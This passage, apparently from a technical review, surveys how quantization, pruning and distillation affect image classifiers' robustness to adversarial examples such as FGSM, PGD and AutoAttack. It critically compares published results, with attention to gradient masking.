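- **Gradients:** each model's own, with a straight-through estimator for the rounding and the true label in the loss.
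- **Settings:** pixel range 0–1, normalization inside the model, evaluation mode; PGD step size 2/255; AutoAttack's standard version.
- **Paired result under FGSM:** 400 images right only for the original, 520 only for the compressed model; McNemar statistic 15.7.
- **Paired result under AutoAttack:** 390 right only for the original, 260 only for the compressed model; McNemar statistic 26.0.
- **Shared images:** of the 8,190 photographs that both models classify correctly when clean, 53.1% survive AutoAttack on the original and 51.6% on the compressed model.
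- **Training runs:** in three runs, the compressed model's AutoAttack accuracy was 1.3, 0.8 and 1.6 points lower than the original's. Its FGSM accuracy was 1.2 and 0.3 points higher in two runs and 0.4 lower in the third.
- **Warnings:** none. Within AutoAttack, the Square Attack broke three further images on the compressed model and none on the original.
- **Shipped version:** the integer model agreed with the simulated one on 9,958 clean images and scored 42.5% on the saved AutoAttack images.
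- **Conclusion:** under AutoAttack at 8/255, the compressed model is 1.3 points less accurate than the original (95% interval 0.8 to 1.8). Its higher FGSM accuracy is not evidence of greater robustness.

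## What tests of quantized models have found

Rounding a network's activations can either erase an adversarial perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose a layer rounds its values to multiples of 0.1. A perturbation of 0.02 that moves a value from 0.10 to 0.12 disappears, because both round to 0.1. If the value starts at 0.14, the same perturbation moves it to 0.16, and the rounded output changes from 0.1 to 0.2, five times the original perturbation. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) used this enlargement in *Defensive Quantization* to explain why their quantized networks did worse under FGSM than the full-precision ones.

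### When rounding erases a perturbation

If the values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, rounding doesn't change the average size of the perturbation. With a rounding step of 0.1, a perturbation of 0.02 crosses a threshold one time in five and then changes the rounded value by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. But because the change is concentrated in fewer values, its Euclidean length is √5 (about 2.2) times as large. Rounding therefore reduces the length only if most values stay away from the thresholds.

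This can easily happen after a ReLU, which sets many values to zero and may leave many others just above it. The networks in *Defensive Quantization* use ReLU6, which also caps values at 6. If a 3-bit grid has eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 6, the levels are 0.86 apart and everything below 0.43 is rounded to zero. Small changes to small activations then vanish, but a larger perturbation pushes more activations over 0.43, and each of those jumps from 0 to 0.86.

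Lin and colleagues used 128 CIFAR-10 test images to measure how much an attack changes the first layer's activations, with and without 3-bit rounding. They calculated the relative difference ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the activations for the clean image and A′ is those for the attacked one. Rounding reduced this difference at small perturbation budgets and increased it at budgets above 3/255.

Rounding the weights works differently. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, write the change in a layer's output as

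(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx,

where W is the layer's weights, ΔW the rounding error, x the layer's input and Δx the perturbation. The first term is the attack's effect on the original layer, and the second is the error that rounding causes even on a clean image. Only the third combines the two. In the first section's 8-bit example, a weight is off by at most 0.002, so for a weight of 0.1 the third term is at most 2% of the first. With 3 bits and the same range, the steps are 0.17 wide and the errors can reach 0.08, nearly as large as the weight itself. By then, though, the second term has usually ruined clean accuracy too, unless the network trained with the rounding in place.

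### How the error grows through the layers

A perturbation of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, small enough for rounding to erase much of it in the first layer. But in an ordinary network, the relative difference between the clean and attacked activations grows from layer to layer. If each of the 13 convolutional layers in a VGG-16 increased it by 20%, it would be about 11 times as large at the end. In the deeper layers, the difference is large enough for rounding to enlarge it further. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect, and in their VGG-16 it was worse with fewer bits.

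Their remedy limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if each is no more than 1, the perturbation can't grow. Calculating the constants exactly at every training step would take too long. Instead, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

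(β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix and β sets the penalty's strength. If WᵀW equals I, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so the layer preserves lengths. Residual networks need one more change, because adding a block's output to its input can double a difference. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average.

They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with activations of 1 to 5 bits and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent without the penalty and with it set to β = 0.001.

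| Activation bits | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Without the penalty, 5-bit activations barely reduce accuracy on clean images but reduce it by 9.1 points under FGSM. A VGG-16 with 5-bit activations lost 25.3 points. With the penalty, quantized networks do slightly better than the full-precision one, although most of the improvement comes from the penalty itself, which adds 9.8 points at full precision.

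The improvement nearly disappears under PGD. A network with 1-bit activations and a slightly stronger penalty scored 53% under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 39% for the ordinary full-precision network. Under ten-step PGD, the two scored 4% and 1%. The 9.1-point loss at 5 bits is also weak evidence, because the full-precision network would fail on those images under PGD anyway. But the ordinary quantized networks also did worse on adversarial images made with a separately trained VGG-16, so the quantized gradient isn't the only cause of the loss.

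Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves accuracy on adversarial images made with other networks, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. Their CIFAR-10 results for networks without adversarial training contradict the claim of consistent improvement. On PGD images made with the VGG-16 at 8/255, accuracy was 64% for the ordinary network and 50% for the network using their method. At 16/255, the network using their method scored 40% on FGSM images made with the VGG-16, slightly below its 42% on FGSM images made with its own gradients. This suggests that the 42% overstates its robustness to FGSM.

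The evidence is better for adversarially trained networks. When Lin and colleagues combined their method with training on PGD images, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% to 50% under PGD and from 83% to 86% on PGD images made on another network, with no loss of clean accuracy. The PGD attack used ten steps, which may be too few to establish the six-point gain.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies of quantized models have reached opposite conclusions about robustness. Song and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks suffer more from quantization than ordinary ones do. In the same year, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that networks with 1-bit weights resisted FGSM best. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to explain such conflicts by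 running many combinations of training and quantization on one network. The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| Study | Network and images | What it rounded | Attack and budget | Did it rule out masking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Activations, 1–5 bits | FGSM at 8/255; PGD at 2, 8 and 16/255 for some networks | Partly, with borrowed images |
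| Bernhard and colleagues | Nine-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Weights alone or with activations, 1–4 bits | Five attacks; 0.03 for the L∞ ones | No; it found masking, but two attacks got round it |
| Gorsline and colleagues | One hidden layer of 100 units, MNIST | Weights, 1–10 bits | FGSM from 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Song and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Weights, 2–4 bits | FGSM, PGD and others; budgets not given | Partly, with borrowed images |
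| Li and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Weights and activations, 2–8 bits | PGD, mainly at 1/255 and 8/255 | No; it names AutoAttack but tabulates only PGD |
| *David and Goliath* | ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights and activations, 8 and 16 bits | Ten attacks with different budgets | Partly, with attacks that use only labels |
| *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 2 bits upwards | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at several budgets | Partly, with AutoAttack |

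Li and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from differences in training. A quantized model can start from random weights, an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Engineers can then round its weights without further training, or train it on clean or adversarial images. The perturbation budget also matters, because results at 1/255 may be a poor guide to results at 8/255.

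Even how earlier studies are classified depends on these details. Li and colleagues list *Defensive Quantization* among the studies in which fewer bits improved robustness. *Defensive Quantization* found that improvement only with the Lipschitz penalty; without it, fewer bits reduced robustness.

### Small budgets

Li and colleagues found that rounding activations gave a large gain in accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 1/255. They trained ResNet-20 networks from random weights on clean images, simulating the rounding during training, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Compared with full precision, rounding only the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.47 percentage points, while rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31.

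Lin and colleagues' mechanism predicts a gain like this because rounding can erase small perturbations, but gradient masking could also produce it. The straight-through estimator is least accurate when a perturbation moves activations by less than one rounding step, which is most likely with a small budget and few bits. The attack is therefore least reliable in the setting where the quantized network appears most robust. The gain from rounding weights is easier to believe, since rounded weights don't block the gradient. A query-based attack at 1/255 would help show how much of the 33 points is real.

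The pattern also appears on ImageNet. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, 2-bit and 4-bit versions of a ResNet-34 were more accurate than the 32-bit network at low perturbation budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew. The attacks included AutoAttack, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation than it would be in a test with PGD alone, although AutoAttack also depends mostly on gradients.

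Gorsline and colleagues found the opposite order on MNIST, where more bits helped at very small budgets and fewer bits helped at larger ones. The changeover came at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, where accuracy was nearly the same at every bit width. More bits helped at very small budgets because the attack was so weak that the networks scored close to their clean accuracy, which is higher with more bits.

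To explain the right side, Gorsline and colleagues propose that coarse weights keep decision boundaries farther from the images. They model the regions between boundaries as simplices, the many-dimensional counterpart of triangles, and estimate the average distance to a boundary as

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2)),

where q is the number of bits per weight and n the number of pixels. Removing one bit doubles the distance. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, the formula gives an average Euclidean distance of about 0.000016 with 1-bit weights. The changeover budget of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, more than 10,000 times as far. The model is meant as a worst case, but one this pessimistic says little about real networks.

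Saturated logits could explain the MNIST result at least as well. The 1-bit networks with ReLU units did best, and ReLU units can output very large sums when every weight has the largest magnitude allowed. Gorsline and colleagues mention masking as a possible reason for the ReLU result but didn't test for it. Rescaling the logits before the attack would be a simple way to check.

Their second task, separating two interleaved spirals of points in a plane, also shows overshooting clearly. As the budget grew, accuracy under FGSM fell to about zero and then rose again, because a long enough step moved a point through the other spiral's region and back into its own.

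### Ordinary networks at 8/255

In Li and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-20 without adversarial training scored between 0.00% and 0.02% under PGD at the customary budget of 8/255, at 4, 6, 8 and 32 bits. A 2-bit network trained from random weights scored 0.01%. Ordinary training therefore left almost no robustness for quantization to change. PGD found a successful perturbation for nearly every image, which limits how much masking there can be at this budget.

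Bernhard and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more varied attacks. Besides FGSM, they ran the basic iterative method (BIM), Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and two attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, ZOO and SPSA. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time, while SPSA changes all of them at once in random directions, which works better when the loss is noisy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Each attack except FGSM used 1,000 images.

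| Attack | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 19 | 18 | 66 |
| BIM | 7 | 8 | 6 | 66 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 73 | 56 |

Rounding only the weights made little difference to any attack stronger than FGSM. Rounding the activations too made ZOO fail on most images, even at 4 bits, because the slopes it measures are often zero, or far too large when an activation crosses a threshold. SPSA fooled the same 4-bit network on every image, so the network's 73% accuracy under ZOO reflects the attack's failure. The binary network's results are another case of the masking described earlier.

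Accuracy under SPSA was slightly higher on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The full-precision network scored 1%, and the networks with 4, 3 and 2 bits for both weights and activations scored 4%, 7% and 14%. The higher scores may reflect a small real benefit from quantization, or quantization may make the loss harder for SPSA to search.

Because attacks transferred poorly between bit-widths, Bernhard and colleagues also tried combining the full-precision network with four quantized ones. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble output a label only if at least four of the five networks gave the same one. It labeled 87% of clean images, and 90% of those labels were correct. It rejected or correctly classified 63% of FGSM images computed on the full-precision network, but only 38% of BIM images computed on the 2-bit one. An attacker who knew all five networks could compute images against them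 jointly, which would be a harder test.

One recent result seems to contradict these findings. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports that an ordinarily trained network scored 3.21% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. The version of it made with quantization-aware training scored 52.64%, and the version rounded after training scored 8.32%. The results table doesn't give the network or the bit-width.

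The same table suggests that the attack was weaker than its stated budget. An adversarially trained full-precision network's accuracy fell only from 78.25% to 74.53% at 0.03, which is close to 8/255. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained network had similar clean accuracy, 77.06%, but PGD at 8/255 reduced it to 46.43%. The budget may have been applied after normalization, which would make the real change only about 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The 52.64% would then be another result at a small budget. Masking is the other obvious explanation, and both could be true. Either way, the 52.64% is poor evidence that quantization-aware training protects a network at 8/255.

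### Adversarially trained networks

Li and colleagues' results suggest that, for adversarially trained networks, the training that accompanies quantization matters far more than the rounding. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images, then under PGD at 8/255.

| How they made the model | 4 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then rounding only | 76.16 / 47.84 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 77.06 / 46.43 |
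| Adversarial training, then fine-tuning on clean images | 88.95 / 0.10 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.93 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial training, then fine-tuning on PGD images | 76.18 / 48.48 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.46 / 46.34 |
| Random weights, then training on PGD images | 72.17 / 45.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 76.30 / 46.83 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on PGD images | 64.95 / 50.29 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 70.65 / 41.25 |

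Post-training quantization preserved robustness as measured by PGD. Fine-tuning on clean images for 60 passes through the data removed it completely. The fine-tuning caused this loss, not the rounding, because the full-precision column also shows 0.00% after the same fine-tuning. An engineer who follows a standard quantization-aware recipe can therefore lose all the benefit of adversarial training and miss the loss by checking only clean accuracy, which rises by more than ten points.

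Li and colleagues write that rounding an adversarially trained model to fewer bits, without further training, makes it less robust. Their table shows a slight rise instead, from 46.43% at full precision to 47.84% at 4 bits. They also write that a middle bit-width did best when they fine-tuned an adversarially trained model on PGD images, but the 4-bit model scored highest. These differences of one or two points were measured with PGD alone, apparently with one training run per model, so they don't establish a trend in either direction.

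The 50.29% in the last row is more suspect. It is the highest score under attack in the table, but the model that got it has the lowest clean accuracy, and the 6-bit version made the same way scored only 37.14%. A masked gradient or an error in the table seems a more likely explanation than an exceptionally robust 4-bit model.

Fine-tuning on PGD images preserves robustness, but the usual seven-step attack adds seven backward passes for every ordinary one. Li and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, training the quantized network to imitate an adversarially trained one without generating new adversarial images. Starting from adversarially trained weights, their 8-bit model reached 45.65% accuracy under PGD with 1% of the training data (500 images) and 48.16% with all of it. Starting from ordinary weights, it reached only 18.52%.

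These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' claim that adversarially trained networks lose more from quantization. For direct evidence, they compare clean accuracy at different bit-widths, not accuracy under attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, rounding to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points for the ordinary network but only 0.9 points for the adversarially trained one. The claim may hold for some coarse rounding schemes, but not in general.

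In Song and colleagues' other tests, the rounding scheme had a large effect on accuracy. They rounded the weights of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet without retraining it. With 3 bits and evenly spaced levels, clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. With logarithmic levels, which are closer together near zero, it fell to 33.9%. They then chose the number of bits for each layer separately, starting at 1 bit and adding more until the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights and of the rounding error were both below set limits.

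This gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last one, 2 bits to nine others and 3 bits to the rest. The average is about 2.8 bits per layer, slightly less than in the uniform 3-bit network, yet clean accuracy recovered to 81.8%. Accuracy under PGD was 48.6%, compared with 46.8% at full precision. Under the stronger of two FGSM settings, however, the quantized network was less accurate than the full-precision one, at 34.7% compared with 36.8%. Adversarial images made on another network lowered its accuracy much less than PGD images made on the quantized network itself, even at a larger perturbation budget, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. Without the values of the budgets, though, these figures can't be compared with other results.

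*Defensive Quantization* describes a case where gradient masking did affect an adversarially trained quantized network. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on PGD images and rounded the activations to 2 bits. With ReLU6, accuracy under PGD was 48.90%, slightly below the full-precision network's 50.51%. With tanh, a function that flattens out for large inputs, accuracy appeared to rise to 71.03%. But on adversarial images made using a VGG-16, the tanh network scored only 61.57%, below the full-precision network's 65.58%. The flat parts of tanh were hiding the gradient, which probably explains the gain that earlier research had reported as a defence.

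### Eight and sixteen bits on microcontrollers

Most of these experiments use fewer bits than shipped products usually do. *David and Goliath* instead tested the 8-bit and 16-bit formats of TensorFlow Lite Micro, software that runs networks on microcontrollers. The CIFAR-10 network was the small ResNet-8 from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark, rounded after training. The paper's main finding is that 8-bit models are generally the most robust, followed by 16-bit models and then floating-point ones.

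That order depends heavily on the attack. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network described earlier resisted the L∞ Square Attack but not attacks that use only labels, so coarse confidence scores may explain its apparent robustness.

The paper's explanation, that quantization increases the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, has a similar problem. For a network of useful size, an attack can show only that the boundary is no farther away than the perturbation it found. If coarse scores force the attack to make larger changes, the boundary will seem farther away even if it isn't.

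*David and Goliath* didn't run white-box attacks directly on the quantized models. It argues that exact gradients are impossible because the number of bits after the binary point varies within each layer, and that converting everything to floating point only produces a transfer test. But those bit counts are fixed and known once the model is finished, so a simulated copy with a straight-through estimator would still allow an approximate white-box attack. This would test the 8-bit model better than images made from the full-precision one. The surrogate attack by Huckelberry and colleagues lowered accuracy almost equally on the 8-bit and floating-point versions, which also gives little reason to expect 8-bit rounding to protect a model.

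### Patches

Rounding in the first layer is unlikely to erase an adversarial patch, because the changes to its pixels can be large. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, a typical patch covered 6 by 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. The paper's summary says that such patches succeed more than 70% of the time even against 2-bit networks. This matches its tests of transfer between architectures on CIFAR-10, where patches succeeded 70% to 76% of the time at 2 bits, but not its ImageNet results. On ImageNet, one kind of patch fooled a 32-bit ResNet-34 between 97% and 99% of the time, depending on the patch's size, but fooled the 2-bit version between 50% and 56% of the time.

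The effect of 8-bit rounding varied even more. When the software chose the rounding scale as the network ran, rounding cut the success rate of one kind of patch from 95.79% to 41.78% on a VGG-16, but only from 84.40% to 82.40% on a ResNet-56.

All these patches were computed on full-precision networks, so the tests have the same bias as a fixed set of FGSM images. Part of the drop at low bit-widths may just be due to poor transfer. An attacker who computed the patch on a good simulation of the quantized network could well do better.

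## What tests of pruned and distilled models have found

Pruning fixes some weights at zero but leaves the network differentiable, so backpropagation still gives the exact input gradient without a straight-through estimator. If a fully connected network loses every weight attached to a pixel, the gradient for that pixel is correctly zero, because the pixel no longer affects the output. Very large logits can still make the gradient vanish, as they can in any network.

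### Why removing weights can help or harm

The three-input logistic regression model from the worked FGSM example shows both effects. Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and its logit is 0.4, so the smallest change that flips the prediction is 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114 per input. Pruning the smallest weight lowers the sum of the absolute weights to 3, so a change of a given size moves the logit less. But pruning also removes that input's contribution of 0.3, which lowers the logit to 0.1, and a change of 0.1/3, or about 0.033 per input, is now enough. If retraining then adjusts the bias and brings the logit back to 0.4, the attacker needs a change of 0.4/3, or about 0.133, which makes the pruned model harder to fool on this example than the original.

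Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, built a theory on the helpful effect. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes and the same clean accuracy t on both, they proved that

accuracy under FGSM ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Sparse weights tend to make ‖w‖₁ small relative to the separation between the classes, which raises this ceiling. They found no such link for L2 attacks on linear models.

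For deep networks, Guo and colleagues started from a known guarantee that no change smaller than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant can flip the prediction. They showed that removing more weights at random further lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant. However, engineers usually remove the smallest weights rather than random ones, and the margin can shrink along with the Lipschitz constant. A network with no weights left has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless. Guo and colleagues concluded that moderate sparsity helps and that over-pruned networks are easier to fool.

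Pruning may also help adversarial training. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that large adversarially trained networks do much worse on attacked new images than on attacked training images, and that a suitable amount of sparsity narrows this gap. Presumably a sparser network has less capacity to memorize the attacks it was trained on.

### Sensitivity concentrated in a few directions

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* makes the case that pruning can harm. A layer is easy to compress when a few filters, or a few directions, carry most of its total weight. Take a layer with 100 singular values, or stretching factors, of 1. Their squares add up to 100, and the layer stretches no signal by more than a factor of 1. A second layer has the same total, but concentrated in four singular values of 5. An engineer can discard the other 96 directions without loss,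 but a perturbation that points in one of the remaining four grows fivefold. In general, if only k singular values are above zero, the largest is at least

‖W‖_F / √k,

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The paper proves looser versions of this for layers that are only approximately compressible, and for whole filters. It then multiplies the layers' bounds together, correcting for how well the strong directions of one layer line up with those of the next. On a small MNIST network, the resulting bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured rise in loss under attack was 0.947.

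On a compressible network with one hidden layer, PGD and NES both lined up with the strongest of these directions. PGD had done so by its sixth step. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the logits for randomly altered images, took about 200 steps. NES doesn't use the network's gradient, so the weakness isn't specific to white-box attacks.

This theory is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues, who remove weights and so shrink their total, because it assumes the total stays constant but becomes more concentrated. Deleting filters from a finished network can't increase how much a layer stretches a signal, so the harm must come from training that makes the network easy to prune or from fine-tuning that enlarges the surviving weights. The newer theory also predicts that zeroing individual weights within a filter helps against L∞ attacks. In a small experiment, a penalty on individual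 weights did offset the damage from concentrating weight in a few rows.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a ResNet-18. Both were trained with increasing strengths of a penalty that pushes whole rows or filters towards zero. The attack was Auto-PGD, at 8/255 for adversarially trained networks and 2/255 for ordinary ones, because nearly all ordinary networks fail at 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell as the networks became more compressible, both in absolute terms and as a share of clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, a very mild penalty first raised accuracy under attack slightly. FGSM, the Square Attack and AutoAttack gave the same pattern.

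The clearest figures are for a vision transformer, a different kind of image network. It had been trained on ImageNet before the researchers fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with the penalty. The attack budget was apparently 2/255.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% |
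| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% |

Mild penalties cost little. Between 0.005 and 0.01, however, clean accuracy drops by 2.8 points and accuracy under attack by 15.

Most of these comparisons are between unpruned networks. When the researchers removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the network trained with the penalty was always less accurate, on both clean and attacked images, than the network trained without it had been before pruning. But as they removed more filters, the accuracy of the network without the penalty collapsed, while the other network's accuracy fell considerably less. An engineer who has to remove most of a network's filters may therefore still want the penalty. Two changes to the procedure also improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. One removes the same share of total filter weight from each layer instead of the same number of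 filters, and the other evens out the sizes of the strongest filters during training.

### Fine-tuning after pruning

The same paper found that fine-tuning lowers a pruned network's robustness faster than its accuracy. A partial explanation is that fine-tuning on clean images wipes out the robustness of an adversarially trained network even without compression, as the quantization tests by Li, Meng and colleagues showed. But robustness also fell faster than clean accuracy when the fine-tuning included adversarial images, which this does not explain. This result suggests that rebuilding a pruned network's accuracy concentrates its sensitivity, as the theory predicts. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

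Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, finding that a few passes of training on PGD images made compressed networks about as robust as full-size networks trained on adversarial images from the start. Before this training, they compressed finished networks either by removing the 80% of filters with the smallest weights or by rounding to 8 bits. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained, compressed network on clean images restored its clean accuracy but significantly reduced its robustness, in line with the quantization results.

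The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Thorsteinsson and colleagues often started from ordinary networks, which have almost no robustness to lose, and measured how much they could add. They trained the full-size networks used for comparison for only 20 passes through the data, and longer training would probably have produced a stronger baseline. They also tested their larger networks with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, so the evidence for the gains doesn't come only from a one-step attack.

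Their recipe is simpler than earlier ones that combined the two goals. In 2019, Ye and colleagues studied pruning and adversarial training together in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, and researchers have since proposed many methods that take robustness into account when choosing which weights to remove. One of these, *S2AP* (2025), reports better adversarial robustness and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* cites benchmarks in which such methods had only a marginal advantage over removing the smallest weights.

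### A 2.5% gain against FGSM

Nascimento and colleagues devote a single sentence to their 2.5% gain for a network with 91% of its arithmetic removed. The model appears to be a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the baseline is presumably the same network before pruning. The paper doesn't give the attack budget or either network's accuracy under attack, or say whether 2.5% means percentage points or a relative increase. If the baseline accuracy were 20%, a relative gain of 2.5% would be only half a percentage point.

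In each round, the pruning method makes one candidate network with fewer layers and another with fewer filters, fine-tunes both briefly, and keeps the one whose internal activations are more similar to those of the network it came from. The chosen network then trains further on ordinary images, and no step is designed to improve robustness.

The paper reports no stronger attack, although its conclusion mentions robustness against "different adversarial attacks". Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no accuracy left under PGD at 8/255, as the quantization tests showed. If the 110-layer network and its pruned version are equally weak under PGD, the 2.5% gain only reflects how well the single FGSM step worked on each. For example, fine-tuning may have enlarged the pruned network's logits and so made the step less effective. The gain could reflect real robustness at a much smaller perturbation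 budget.

Without a PGD test, the result supports only the claim that pruning didn't make this network easier to fool with FGSM at the unstated budget. Nascimento and colleagues also found that a network with 96% of its arithmetic removed gained almost 4% on images damaged by ordinary causes such as noise and blur. Gradient masking can't explain that gain because the test doesn't depend on gradients, but the test doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

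### Pruned networks with faulty weights

Memory faults can also remove weights by leaving them stuck at zero. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* simulated such faults in a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST digits, trained on PGD images with a budget of 0.3, so the results may not carry over to CIFAR-10. The researchers pruned the smallest weights, retrained the network, and then set random surviving weights to zero without retraining again. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations for the faulty networks.

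| Weights pruned | FGSM, no faults | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1 | 91.2 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 40% | 93.9 | 91.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 92.2 | 89.6 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Pruning 80% of the weights lowered accuracy under PGD by less than 2 points, while random faults in 40% of the weights lowered the unpruned network's accuracy by about 31 points. Both operations set weights to zero, so the difference must come from which weights are zeroed and from the retraining.

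Networks with 40% of their weights pruned seem to tolerate faults best, but with five runs and standard deviations of up to 31 points, this could easily be chance. The paper concludes only that pruning didn't clearly increase sensitivity to faults. Adversarial training did appear to increase it, since adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones. At a fault rate of 80%, every version's accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

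### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence whose oversized logits hide the gradient, used distillation to protect a model rather than compress it. The student was the same size as its teacher, and both were trained with their logits divided by the temperature.

Suppose the temperature is 20 and the student learns to give the correct class a probability of 99%, with the rest spread evenly over the nine other classes. The correct class's logit must then exceed each of the others by 6.8 after division by the temperature, and so by 136 before it. Without the division, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁹, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

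Again dividing the logits by 20 restores the 99% and a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2016 with attacks that work directly on the logits. These attacks succeeded as reliably on distilled networks as on ordinary ones.

The same fault can arise by accident, because distillation for compression often uses a temperature too. Many engineers also train the student on the true labels without dividing its logits by the temperature, which should keep them smaller. The margin check on clean images also works for these students.

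### Students of robust teachers

Robust distillation trains the student on attacks against itself, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher. For each batch of training images, most versions do the following:

1. Use several small gradient steps to find a perturbation that pushes the student's output away from the desired one.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for the clean image, the attacked image or both.
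3. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities on the attacked image move closer to the teacher's.

Adversarial distillation is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the plain labels. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) traces it to a 2020 method called ARD. A successor, RSLAD, also uses the teacher's outputs to search for the perturbation. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CGARD, which searches for a second altered image within the perturbation budget, on which the teacher is at least as confident of the correct class as on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on both altered images.

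Li, Liu and colleagues compared these methods on two small CIFAR-10 students, using a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 84.75% clean accuracy and 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. Squeeze training is the form of adversarial training that produced the teacher. Its results in the table are for students trained without a teacher.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, AutoAttack |
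|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28 | 0.00 | 91.82 | 0.00 |
| PGD images, no teacher | 82.50 | 48.04 | 79.99 | 45.11 |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.43 | 50.01 | 80.05 | 47.12 |
| ARD | 83.29 | 50.01 | 81.80 | 48.67 |
| RSLAD | 82.98 | 51.49 | 83.11 | 50.28 |
| CGARD | 82.96 | 52.46 | 82.19 | 50.86 |

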